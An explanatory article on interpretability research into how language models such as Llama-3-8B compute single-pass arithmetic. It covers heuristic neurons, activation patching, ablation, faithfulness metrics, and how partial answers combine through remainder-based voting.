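# Bags of heuristics and unified algorithms in language model arithmetic

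## How a language model produces the answer to a sum

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Nobody programs arithmetic into the model, but it will usually continue "226 - 68 =" with 158. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, have spent several years working out how models do this.

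Researchers have not settled on one description of how language models add. Some find many small components that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern. Others, studying some of the same models, find an orderly method that places numbers on circles and rotates them. It is not obvious whether these findings conflict, or whether a model that works in either way deserves credit for its right answers.

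Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns single-pass answers, where the model gives the answer as the next token without writing any working. Most of it comes from GPT-J, Pythia and Meta's Llama 3, small models with public weights released between 2021 and 2024. Today's strongest models prove open theorems and can write out their working, which is a different process from answering at once. The evidence is about how models compute single-pass answers, so it doesn't set a limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

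### From the prompt to the answer

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. In the Llama 3 models, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*). So "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens (226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign), and the answer is one token. Other models, such as Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, split numbers into digits and would need three steps to produce 158. This is why Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran their subtraction tests only on Llama, and it is one reason so much of the literature is about Llama. But a single token for 226 does not show its digits separately, so the model cannot subtract column by column, as taught in school, unless it first recovers the digits.

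The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any position is a running total of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which every layer reads from and adds to but which does no processing itself.

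The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the equals sign, which initially contains no information about 226 or 68. Attention heads bring that information over by assigning weights to the current and earlier positions and adding a weighted copy of their contents to the current one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the main study of the bag of heuristics, found three heads in Llama-3-8B that do this for all four operations. A head in layer 2 copies from the operator, a head in layer 15 from the second number and a head in layer 16 from the first. Performance held up when the researchers cut every earlier route by which other tokens could influence the copied positions, so the head in layer 15 brings over information about 68 but not 226.

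Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *All for One*, using sums of three numbers. They replaced the early-layer vectors with averages that carried no information about the other numbers in the prompt. Llama-3-8B still answered almost as well as before, provided that the last position could copy from the others in layers 15 and 16. Their averages kept the operators fixed, so the experiment could not have detected whether the model copies the operator in layer 2. The result is evidence against the model solving a sum like 42 + 20 + 15 by computing 62 early, at the position of the 20, and adding the 15 later. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists the same heads in layers 15 and 16 among five that transfer information in this task.

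Once the numbers have arrived, the remaining work falls mostly to the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process one position at a time. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron *i* has two vectors that training has fixed: a key **k**ᵢ, which sets the pattern that triggers it, and a value **v**ᵢ, which it writes. For an incoming vector **x**, the neuron's activation is aᵢ = σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ), where σ is a simple function that passes strong matches and suppresses most others. The layer's output is the sum

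a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + a₃**v**₃ + …

over all its neurons. This reading comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Llama 3 multiplies two such matches together to get each activation, but its output is still a sum of the same form. In the first MLP layer Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to numbers above 100, which include 226, and another that responds to numbers ending in 8, which include 68. Much later, in layer 24, a neuron at the equals sign responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

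After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is three points higher is about 20 times as probable. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with one term for every head and every MLP layer. Researchers can also calculate how many points a single neuron adds to the logit for the token 158.

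### How researchers test what a component does

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 might still play no part in producing them. To find out, researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model on one prompt, save the activity of its components, and then run it on a second prompt while overwriting one component with the saved activity. Nikankin and colleagues patched activity from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =" and watched the probabilities of 158 and 38. With P for a probability before the patch and P* for the same probability after it, their measure of a component's effect is

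E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

which grows as the patch raises the wrong answer or lowers the right one. By this measure very few attention heads matter, while most MLP layers do.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching picks out components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, so the results depend on which prompts are paired. A component that registers only that the text is arithmetic has the same activity on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching. Putting the wrong activity into a run that would have succeeded tests whether a component is necessary. Putting the right activity into a run on the other prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. A component can pass either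 test and fail the other.

Researchers can also use ablation, which needs no second prompt. They set a component's activity to zero, or fix it at its average over many prompts (mean ablation), and measure how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer mean ablation, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can understate a component's importance, since some models have backup components that take over when the usual one is disabled. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

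A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the model's internal vectors, without intervening on the model. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates, and the probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. This shows fairly well when the answer appears, but it does not prove that the model uses the information in the form the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that little follows from a probe's success alone.

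With these tools researchers try to isolate a circuit, a subset of components that does the job by itself. Faithfulness measures how far they have succeeded. For a circuit *c* in a model *M*, Nikankin and colleagues define it as

F(c) = [ NL(c) − NL(∅) ] / [ NL(M) − NL(∅) ]

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, NL(M) its value in the intact model, and NL(∅) its value when they mean-ablate everything. If NL were 0.40 with everything ablated, 1 in the full model and 0.97 for the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.57 / 0.60, or 0.95. Their circuit for Llama-3-8B averages 0.96 over the four operations. Six attention heads, along with the MLP layers, are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication takes 20 heads to reach 0.90.

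The correct token ranks first only when its ratio is exactly 1, so a circuit can score well on a sum and still rank another number first. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the sums right. Mamidanna and colleagues use "faithfulness" for an accuracy measure, the share of the full model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right, so their figure is not comparable with this one.

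*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter ablates. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a task in which the small model GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives something. One well-known circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation, but 0.644 when activity from other prompts replaces the averages. Even at 0.956, it agrees with the model on 99.5% of the model's right answers and only 15.2% of its wrong ones. They mostly studied language, but the concern also applies to sums, because Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only prompts that the model completes correctly. A high score on such prompts is good evidence about how the model succeeds, but its errors need separate study, and judging its competence requires both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and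 colleagues, 2026) adds that strict proof of necessity and sufficiency is often unattainable, because many behaviours use several redundant pathways.

### Three ways to get a sum right

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each question. For additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, it would need 90,601 entries, or roughly half that if it treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one question. It can't answer a question that has no entry. A model that worked this way would get the sums in its training data right but would have to guess at any other sum, even if a neighbouring one appeared there.

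A unified algorithm is a single procedure whose steps together give the right answer for every input in its domain. Column subtraction is a familiar example. To compute 226 − 68, we borrow and subtract 8 from 16 to get 8, borrow again and subtract 6 from 11 to get 5, and then write the remaining 1, which gives 158. The same steps work whether or not anyone has posed the question before, so a model that uses a unified algorithm should succeed on unseen sums across the whole domain. Any errors should come from the procedure itself, such as a slip in borrowing or a number too long for the space available.

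A bag of heuristics lies between a lookup table and a unified algorithm. It is an unordered collection of rules, each of which applies to many sums but cannot determine the answer to any of them alone. One rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results that end in 8, and together they leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates until further rules separate them. Such a system can answer new sums because its existing rules apply to them, but how many it gets right depends on how well the rules happen to overlap. Its accuracy should therefore be lower on some families of sums than on others, and its errors should often be partly right, such as 168 for 158, where only the tens digit is wrong. The difference from a lookup table is one of degree, since a rule narrow enough to cover a single sum is a table entry.

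Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers examine the model's internal computations. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300. A large table with some gaps could produce these scores, and so could a good bag of heuristics or an algorithm with occasional errors.

This also raises the philosophical question of when a correct answer is due to competence, meaning a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task across a range of conditions. A performer earns credit when its success is due to competence and not to luck. The same tests show how a system could succeed without competence. They use whole-number division, so that 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11, and half of the permitted questions have the answer 0. A device that always printed 0 would be right half the time and would deserve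 no credit. GPT-J scores 64% on those divisions and 9% on subtraction, which makes the 64% look much less like skill. By contrast, few people would deny credit to someone who carries out column subtraction correctly. A bag of heuristics is harder to judge. Its answers are not accidental, since they come from rules that track real features of the numbers, but no single rule amounts to subtraction, and the collection fails on some sums that look no harder than the ones it gets right. Philosophers' accounts differ on whether that is enough for competence, and on how much failure is compatible with competence.

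## Neurons that each detect a narrow numerical pattern

The argument over whether models add with a bag of heuristics began in October 2024, when Nikankin and colleagues released the study that produced the Llama-3-8B circuit, which they presented the next year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They wanted to know whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or recall sums from the training data, and they concluded that models do something in between. Other researchers had just reached a similar view of a model that predicts legal moves in a board game. The arithmetic result was more surprising because simple rules may be enough to tell which moves are legal, but no simple rule gives the right answer to every sum.

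### From layers to single neurons

The study covered Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems with numbers from 0 to 300. The researchers left out worked examples because these might have brought in components unrelated to calculation. For each of the four operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

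The circuit and probe results indicated that MLP neurons in the upper half of Llama-3-8B probably produce the answer at the equals sign. Each layer has about 14,000 neurons. The researchers patched them one at a time, using the same measure of effect as for whole layers, and found that only a few made much difference. For each operation, they then kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers, and fixed the rest at their average activations. Faithfulness stayed high.

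The important neurons vary with the operation. Of all the neurons that appear in either of two operations' sets of 3,200, an average of 54% appear in both. Nikankin and colleagues therefore treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as having separate circuits at the level of neurons, even though the operations share several attention heads.

The first MLP layer also matters because it adds information about each number for later layers to use. Here too, 1% of the neurons is enough. One of the layer's neurons responds both to 17 and to numbers near 170, which are far from 17 in value but begin with the same digits.

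### Five kinds of pattern

To find out what each neuron responds to, the researchers ran the model on every pair of numbers and plotted the neuron's activation as a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to a first number below 50 appears as a band along one edge. To find out how each neuron affects the output, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the neuron's value vector by the model's final matrix. This gives the logits that the neuron would add if it alone determined the output.

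Some neurons respond to the two numbers jointly, and their value vectors promote the matching results. Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. One example is the neuron for results between 150 and 180, which raises the logits of the tokens in that interval. Indirect heuristics respond to only one of the two numbers, and their value vectors often promote no relevant answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds to small numbers in an addition, but the tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. It presumably contributes to the answer through later layers that use its output.

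After studying many grids by eye, the researchers settled on five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Subtraction, layer 24: results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a given remainder | Multiplication, layer 30: multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | one of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places | Addition, layer 31: results with 6 as the tens digit |
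| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | Subtraction, layer 30: favours the answer 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Division, layer 24: results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Most of these types come in many versions. The intervals are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide, except in division, and they overlap. The modulo type covers remainders on division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. It leaves out 10 because that remainder is the last digit, which the digit patterns already cover. In a digit pattern, a dot stands for any digit, so "1.2" fits 102, 112, 122 and so on to 192.

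Some of the neurons fit their descriptions very closely. The top ten tokens for the multiples-of-13 neuron are 585, 936, 546, 637, 975, 455, 910, 819, 715 and 364, all multiples of 13. Column multiplication doesn't include a check for divisibility by 13, so this neuron looks much more like something the model picked up from data than a step in a school method.

The labels fit some other neurons only loosely. One addition neuron in layer 31 has labels for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit. Its top ten tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259, so all three labels approximate a single pattern, results in the 250s.

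### How a neuron gets its label

The researchers needed an automatic procedure to match 3,200 neurons for each operation with hundreds of possible rules. For example, they might test whether a neuron implements the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180" in addition.

1. They run the model on all 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activation at the equals sign for each.
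2. Because this is a direct heuristic, they multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer. The product measures how strongly the neuron supports the right answer to that sum. For an indirect heuristic they skip this step and use the activation alone.
3. They list the sums that fit the rule. There are 5,146 with a result in this interval.
4. They list the 5,146 sums on which the neuron scored highest.
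5. They count the sums that appear on both lists and divide by 5,146. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

In this example, the neuron must have 3,088 sums in common with the rule to receive its label. The researchers compared every neuron with every rule in this way, and one neuron could receive several labels. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons received at least one. The researchers could not recognize a pattern in the grids of the others.

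Since the two lists are equally long, a neuron can be given a label even if 40% of its top sums don't fit the rule and 40% of the sums that do fit are missing from its list. There is no independent record of what each neuron does, so the researchers could not measure how many labels were wrong. Instead, they estimated the errors by hand at different thresholds and chose 0.6 as the best compromise between false labels and missed ones.

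This threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones, so the narrow labels are better evidence of specialization. In a random list of 5,146 sums, about 6% would have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron is very unlikely to score 0.6 on that rule by accident. But half of all sums have an even result, so a random list would score 0.5 on the rule "the result is even", and a fairly weak preference for even results would earn a neuron that label.

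### Switching the neurons off

To check that the labelled neurons affect the answers, Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed one heuristic at a time by setting all the neurons with that label to zero. They tested the model on 100 sums that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that fit, and generally fell less on the others.

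The method partly explains the difference between the two groups. It selects neurons for a direct heuristic because they support the right answer most strongly on the sums that fit it, so removing them should hurt those sums most. The size of the fall in accuracy is more informative, because these neurons could have been active on the right sums and still contributed too little to change any answers. According to the researchers, accuracy did not fall further because some neurons don't respond to many of the sums that fit their rule, and because each sum fits several rules, so other neurons still support the answer.

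In the second experiment, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to each sum, given the two numbers and the correct result. They removed the neurons that scored highest for those heuristics and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that did not apply. Removing the matched neurons reduced accuracy far more in all four models, and the effect was clearer in the two Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J. Even in Pythia, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

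This is stronger evidence than the first experiment gave, because the labels predicted which few neurons a particular sum depends on. In the control, removing the same number of other heuristic neurons hurt performance much less.

### Steering the model to a chosen answer

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to change a model's answers to other answers they chose, whereas ablation can only spoil an answer. Using 10,000 additions with results below 1,000, they picked out the 320 neurons with the largest effects in the upper half of Llama-3-8B. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%.

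They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the digits of the result from the activity of the 320 neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time for the ones, tens and hundreds, and its weights showed which neurons mattered most for each digit. For example, to turn an answer that ends in 6 into one that ends in 7, such as 136 into 137 for 120 + 16, Du and colleagues set the 50 most important neurons for a final 6 to zero and the 50 most important neurons for a final 7 to their average activity on sums whose result ends in 7.

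Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked 81.4% of the time for the ones place and 68.1% for the tens. For the hundreds it worked only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons. The method also worked less well in other models and for subtraction. Success in the ones place was about 49% in Llama-3.2-3B and 42% in Llama-3-70B. For subtraction in Llama-3-8B it was about 61%, and this required 150 neurons.

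The same intervention corrected 213 of 388 answers with a wrong ones digit. It requires knowing the correct digit in advance, so it can't be used to make a model more accurate. But it shows that intervening on a small number of neurons can correct many of these errors, which fits the view that the neurons help determine the digit rather than merely reflect it.

Success also depended on which digit replaced which. For sums whose result ended in 0, the rates were:

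| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.6% | 95.2% | 89.1% | 29.9% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 93.4% |

Changing a 0 to a 9 was almost as easy as changing it to a 1, while changing it to a 4, 5 or 6 was hard. The digits behave as if they were arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0. There is no obvious reason for this pattern if the model has ten unrelated rules, one for each final digit. Du and colleagues suspect a link with the circular representation of numbers that other researchers have described, but they did not test it.

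### Why the heuristics sometimes fail

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's wrong answers. A sum might fit too few rules, so that too few neurons support the right answer. Or enough neurons might have rules that fit the sum, but they either fail to respond to it or have value vectors that give the right answer too little weight.

The researchers compared 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The total contribution of all the heuristic neurons to the logit of the correct answer was slightly higher for the sums it got right. The researchers concluded that weak support for the right answer causes most of the failures.

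The evidence for that conclusion is thin because the sample and the difference are both small. The measure also covers only the right answer, while a model makes a mistake when another number has a higher logit. The neurons could add as much as usual to the logit for 158, and the model would still answer 168 if they added a little more to the logit for 168. Explaining a particular error would require comparing what the neurons contribute to both numbers.

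### How the heuristics develop in training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so the researchers could study when the heuristics appear. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest point at which it did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The neurons that carry a given label in the finished model acquired it gradually, with a larger share in place at each successive checkpoint. Each checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that the model later lost, but the ones it shared with the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at that point. When the researchers repeated the ablation of matched neurons at every checkpoint, removing 25 per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. They therefore found no sign that the model had relied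 on a different mechanism earlier in training.

This history begins at step 23,000, and another mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then. Even after training, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right. The Llama models are much more accurate and may have developed differently.

### Whether the labels rule out an algorithm

These experiments are good evidence that a small set of neurons produces the answers and that most of these neurons respond to patterns people can describe. The stronger claim in the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* doesn't follow from the labels. A network that did carry out column addition would need some component that becomes active when the last digit of the result is 8. The labelling procedure would classify that component as a digit-pattern heuristic, and it would find similar labels for the components that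 handle the other digits. Examining components one by one could therefore turn up heuristics everywhere in a network that follows an algorithm.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B that mainly affect the hundreds, tens or ones digit of the answer. Among the neurons most sensitive to each digit, they saw many of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described, usually in the expected group. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results was in the ones group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of a digit-by-digit process. Their inspection was small and they judged the plots by eye, so it shows only that the two descriptions can fit the same neurons.

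*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from Llama-3.1-8B, where a neuron for odd sums and a neuron for even sums form one part of a larger addition mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as the rotation of numbers on circles. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied the first two of these models. They already knew of evidence for circular features in addition but regarded it as a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

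Another difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they defined the five types by looking for patterns that people can recognize, so the procedure can only find patterns of those kinds. The 91% figure also depends heavily on how many patterns are tested. The modulo type alone includes 83 different remainders, and each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. When Du and colleagues applied the same kind of test with a threshold of 0.6 but only their own 30 rules, one for each digit in each place of the result, just 66 of their 320 neurons received a label. Yet their linear classifier recovered the digits with more than 90% accuracy from all 320 neurons together. Much of the information about a digit must therefore lie in neurons that don't individually count as detectors for it, and a list of single-neuron rules leaves that information out.

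The labels also change with the format of the problem. Naganna and colleagues applied the original categories and the 0.6 threshold to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for the same problems whether they are written in symbols, Python code or words. For addition, 594 of the 784 shared neurons received a label, and for division, 424 of 768 did. On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had the same set of labels in all three formats. That is far more than chance would produce, and the sets that did not match still overlapped a good deal. The labels evidently capture something real about the neurons, but they are too unstable to serve as exact statements of the rules a model follows.

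The choice of models also limits the conclusion. All four treat the numbers in these tests as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a token for each digit might give different results. Baeumel and colleagues point out that digit-token models learn a different task, since they need only the next digit at each step. We could therefore infer little about digit-token models from a lack of algorithms in single-token models.

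It is also unclear whether the heuristics form a bag in the strict sense of an unordered collection. The researchers' account of indirect heuristics suggests some order, because the neurons that implement them are useful only if later neurons build on their output. The researchers contrast the model's imperfect accuracy with a real algorithm, but a model that ran an algorithm with slightly inaccurate internal values would also make mistakes. The ablations can't settle the question, because removing a neuron could do the same damage whether it supported the answer independently or supplied something that later neurons needed.

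## How partial answers combine into an exact one

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can't pick out 158 by itself, because 31 whole numbers lie in that range. Several imprecise rules can still leave a single answer if they are imprecise in different ways. For 226 − 68, three rules are enough:

1. The result lies between 150 and 180. This leaves 31 candidates.
2. The result ends in 8. This leaves 158, 168 and 178.
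3. The result leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. This leaves only 158, since 168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 1.

The rules work well together because the range rule selects consecutive numbers, while the other two select numbers at regular intervals. Another range rule, such as "between 140 and 190", would have removed nothing. Some results would need a fourth rule. For example, 150 and 180 both end in 0 and are divisible by 3, so rules of these three kinds can't separate them.

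This example is only an illustration. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of all three types in Llama-3-8B, but they did not show that these particular rules determine the answer to this problem.

### From elimination to voting

A language model adds up contributions to each number's logit rather than eliminating candidates. According to Nikankin and colleagues, each neuron that matches 226 − 68 raises the logit of 158 only slightly, so 158 can end up with the highest logit even if some neurons don't contribute to it. Elimination, by contrast, fails after a single mistake. If the last-digit rule wrongly pointed to 9, it would leave 159, 169 and 179, and the remainder rule would then select 179.

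Imagine six neurons, each of which adds one point to the logit of every number that fits its rule:

| Rule | 158 | 152 | 168 | 458 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 on division by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 on division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
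| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No other number from 0 to 999 gets more than four points. If one of the neurons fails to respond, 158 still wins with five points. If the last-digit neuron and the division-by-5 neuron both fail, 158 ties with 152 and 155 on four points.

A wrong vote does more harm than a missing one because it also adds a point to a wrong answer. If the model activates a neuron for "last digit is 2" instead of the one for 8, then 158 and 152 tie at five points each. If the vote on the remainder after division by 5 also goes to numbers with remainder 2, then 152 wins by six points to four, and the answer is wrong only in its last digit.

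The result is more secure when many neurons implement each rule. With five neurons per rule, the lead of 158 over 152 would grow from 2 points to 10. After the softmax, 158 would be about 22,000 times as probable as 152, up from about 7 times. A few scattered failures would then matter little, but failures that all favoured the same wrong answer could still add up.

Real neurons fit their labels less neatly than these six. One addition neuron in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B is labeled for results with 6 as the tens digit, but the ten tokens it promotes most all end in 63 or 64. It promotes both 163 and 164, so other neurons have to distinguish between them.

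### Remainders and the Chinese remainder theorem

The remainder rules have a useful property. To find the remainder, or residue, of a sum, difference or product, it is enough to know the residues of the two original numbers. For 226 − 68:

| Divisor | Residue of 226 | Residue of 68 | Difference | Residue of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | −3, equivalent to 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
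| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Remainders on division by 7 repeat every seven numbers, so −3 is equivalent to 4. Each row is a separate small calculation, and nothing passes between rows the way a borrow passes between columns in subtraction.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1, every combination of residues identifies exactly one number from 0 up to, but not including, the product of the divisors. For the divisors 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 1,001, the residues 4, 4 and 2 identify 158 and no other number from 0 to 1,000.

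If two numbers have the same residues modulo 7, 11 and 13, their difference is a multiple of all three, and therefore of their product, 1,001. Two different numbers from 0 to 1,000 differ by at most 1,000, so they can't have the same combination of residues. There are 1,001 numbers and 1,001 possible combinations, so each combination belongs to exactly one number.

The earliest known example is a problem in *Sunzi Suanjing*, a Chinese text written between the 3rd and 5th centuries. The problem is to find a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. The smallest answer is 23. Computer programs now use the same idea to split calculations with very large integers into many small, independent ones.

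However, residues are a poor guide to size. We can't tell from the residues of 158 whether it is larger than 500 until we combine them, and 159, though only one larger, has a different residue from 158 for each of the three divisors. Range neurons supply the missing information about size.

The modulo neurons in Llama-3-8B include some for 7, 11 and 13, so residues could in principle identify any number that the model has a token for. This would require reliable neurons for every residue of the result, and the labels don't show that these exist. A model can also have the residues of the two numbers without combining them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports this in Llama-3.2-1B after further training on arithmetic. Probes could recover the last digit of each number in an addition, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent.

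### How much redundancy is enough

Engineers use residues to build systems that tolerate a known number of errors. *A Blueprint for Precise and Fault-Tolerant Analog Neural Networks* (2023) describes redundant residue number systems, which store residues for more divisors than they need. With *k* extra divisors, a system can detect up to *k* wrong residues and correct up to half that many by majority logic.

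For example, suppose we use the divisors 17 and 19 as well as 7, 11 and 13. Two different numbers from 0 to 1,000 can share at most two of the five residues, because sharing three would put them at least 1,001 apart. If one of the residues for 158 is wrong, 158 still matches the other four, while any other number matches at most three. If two are wrong, 158 matches only three, and another number may match four.

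An engineer chooses the divisors to guarantee this margin. A language model learns its rules without anyone designing them to provide one, so its margin may be wide for one sum and narrow for another that looks just as easy.

There is also a mathematical account of how a network could learn to vote in this way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained only to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by a fixed number *n*. Their neurons' activity rises and falls in regular waves as the numbers increase. The researchers model the logit of a candidate answer *k* to *a* + *b* as a sum of *m* waves:

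h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n)

Each f is the frequency of one wave. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the logit is *m*. One wave alone may raise the logits of some wrong answers nearly as much as that of the right one. But waves of different frequencies raise the logits of different wrong answers, so their contributions to any one wrong answer partly cancel.

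McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. By their formula, with 1,000 possible answers, 21 randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 10 points ahead of every other. If each wave contributes up to one point, as in the formula, the right answer then has a probability above 97%. For a million possible answers, 37 frequencies would give at least as large a lead with the same reliability.

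The method is called an approximate Chinese remainder theorem because each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, as a residue does, but responds more strongly to some members of the group than to others. The proof shows that imprecise partial answers from only a few kinds of neuron can combine into an exact one. But it assumes perfectly regular waves, and the networks had only one task, so it leaves open whether language models combine partial answers in the same way.

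### A rough size and an exact last digit

The simplest way to combine size with a residue uses only an estimate of the answer and its last digit. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so if the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines which one it is. For example, if 226 − 68 is in the range 153 to 162 and ends in 8, it must be 158. Eleven consecutive numbers could leave two possibilities, since the range 148 to 158 includes both 148 and 158.

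The estimate can come from rough versions of the original numbers. Suppose a system adding 36 and 59 estimates the sum using only the facts that one number is between 35 and 39 and the other is between 55 and 59. The sum must then be between 90 and 98. The last digits, 6 and 9, mean that the sum ends in 5, and the only such number in that range is 95.

This method has no separate step for carrying the 1. In column addition, we need the carry to raise the tens digit from 3 + 5 = 8 to 9. Here, the estimate already puts the sum in the nineties. But the estimate has to be accurate enough. If it put the sum between 96 and 105, the only number in that range with the correct last digit would be 105, which is ten too high.

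Combining two partial answers also saves storage. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. If we divide those numbers into 20 bands of five, a table for pairs of bands has 400 entries, and a table for pairs of last digits has 100. Together, these 500 entries determine all 10,000 sums exactly.

### Why the number of neurons does not rule out memorization

Llama-3-8B can't have a separate neuron for every sum, because it has 3,200 important neurons for 90,601 additions. If each neuron stored the answer to one sum, they would cover fewer than 4% of the additions, far fewer than the model gets right. Even if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 shared an answer, there would be about 14 sums for each neuron.

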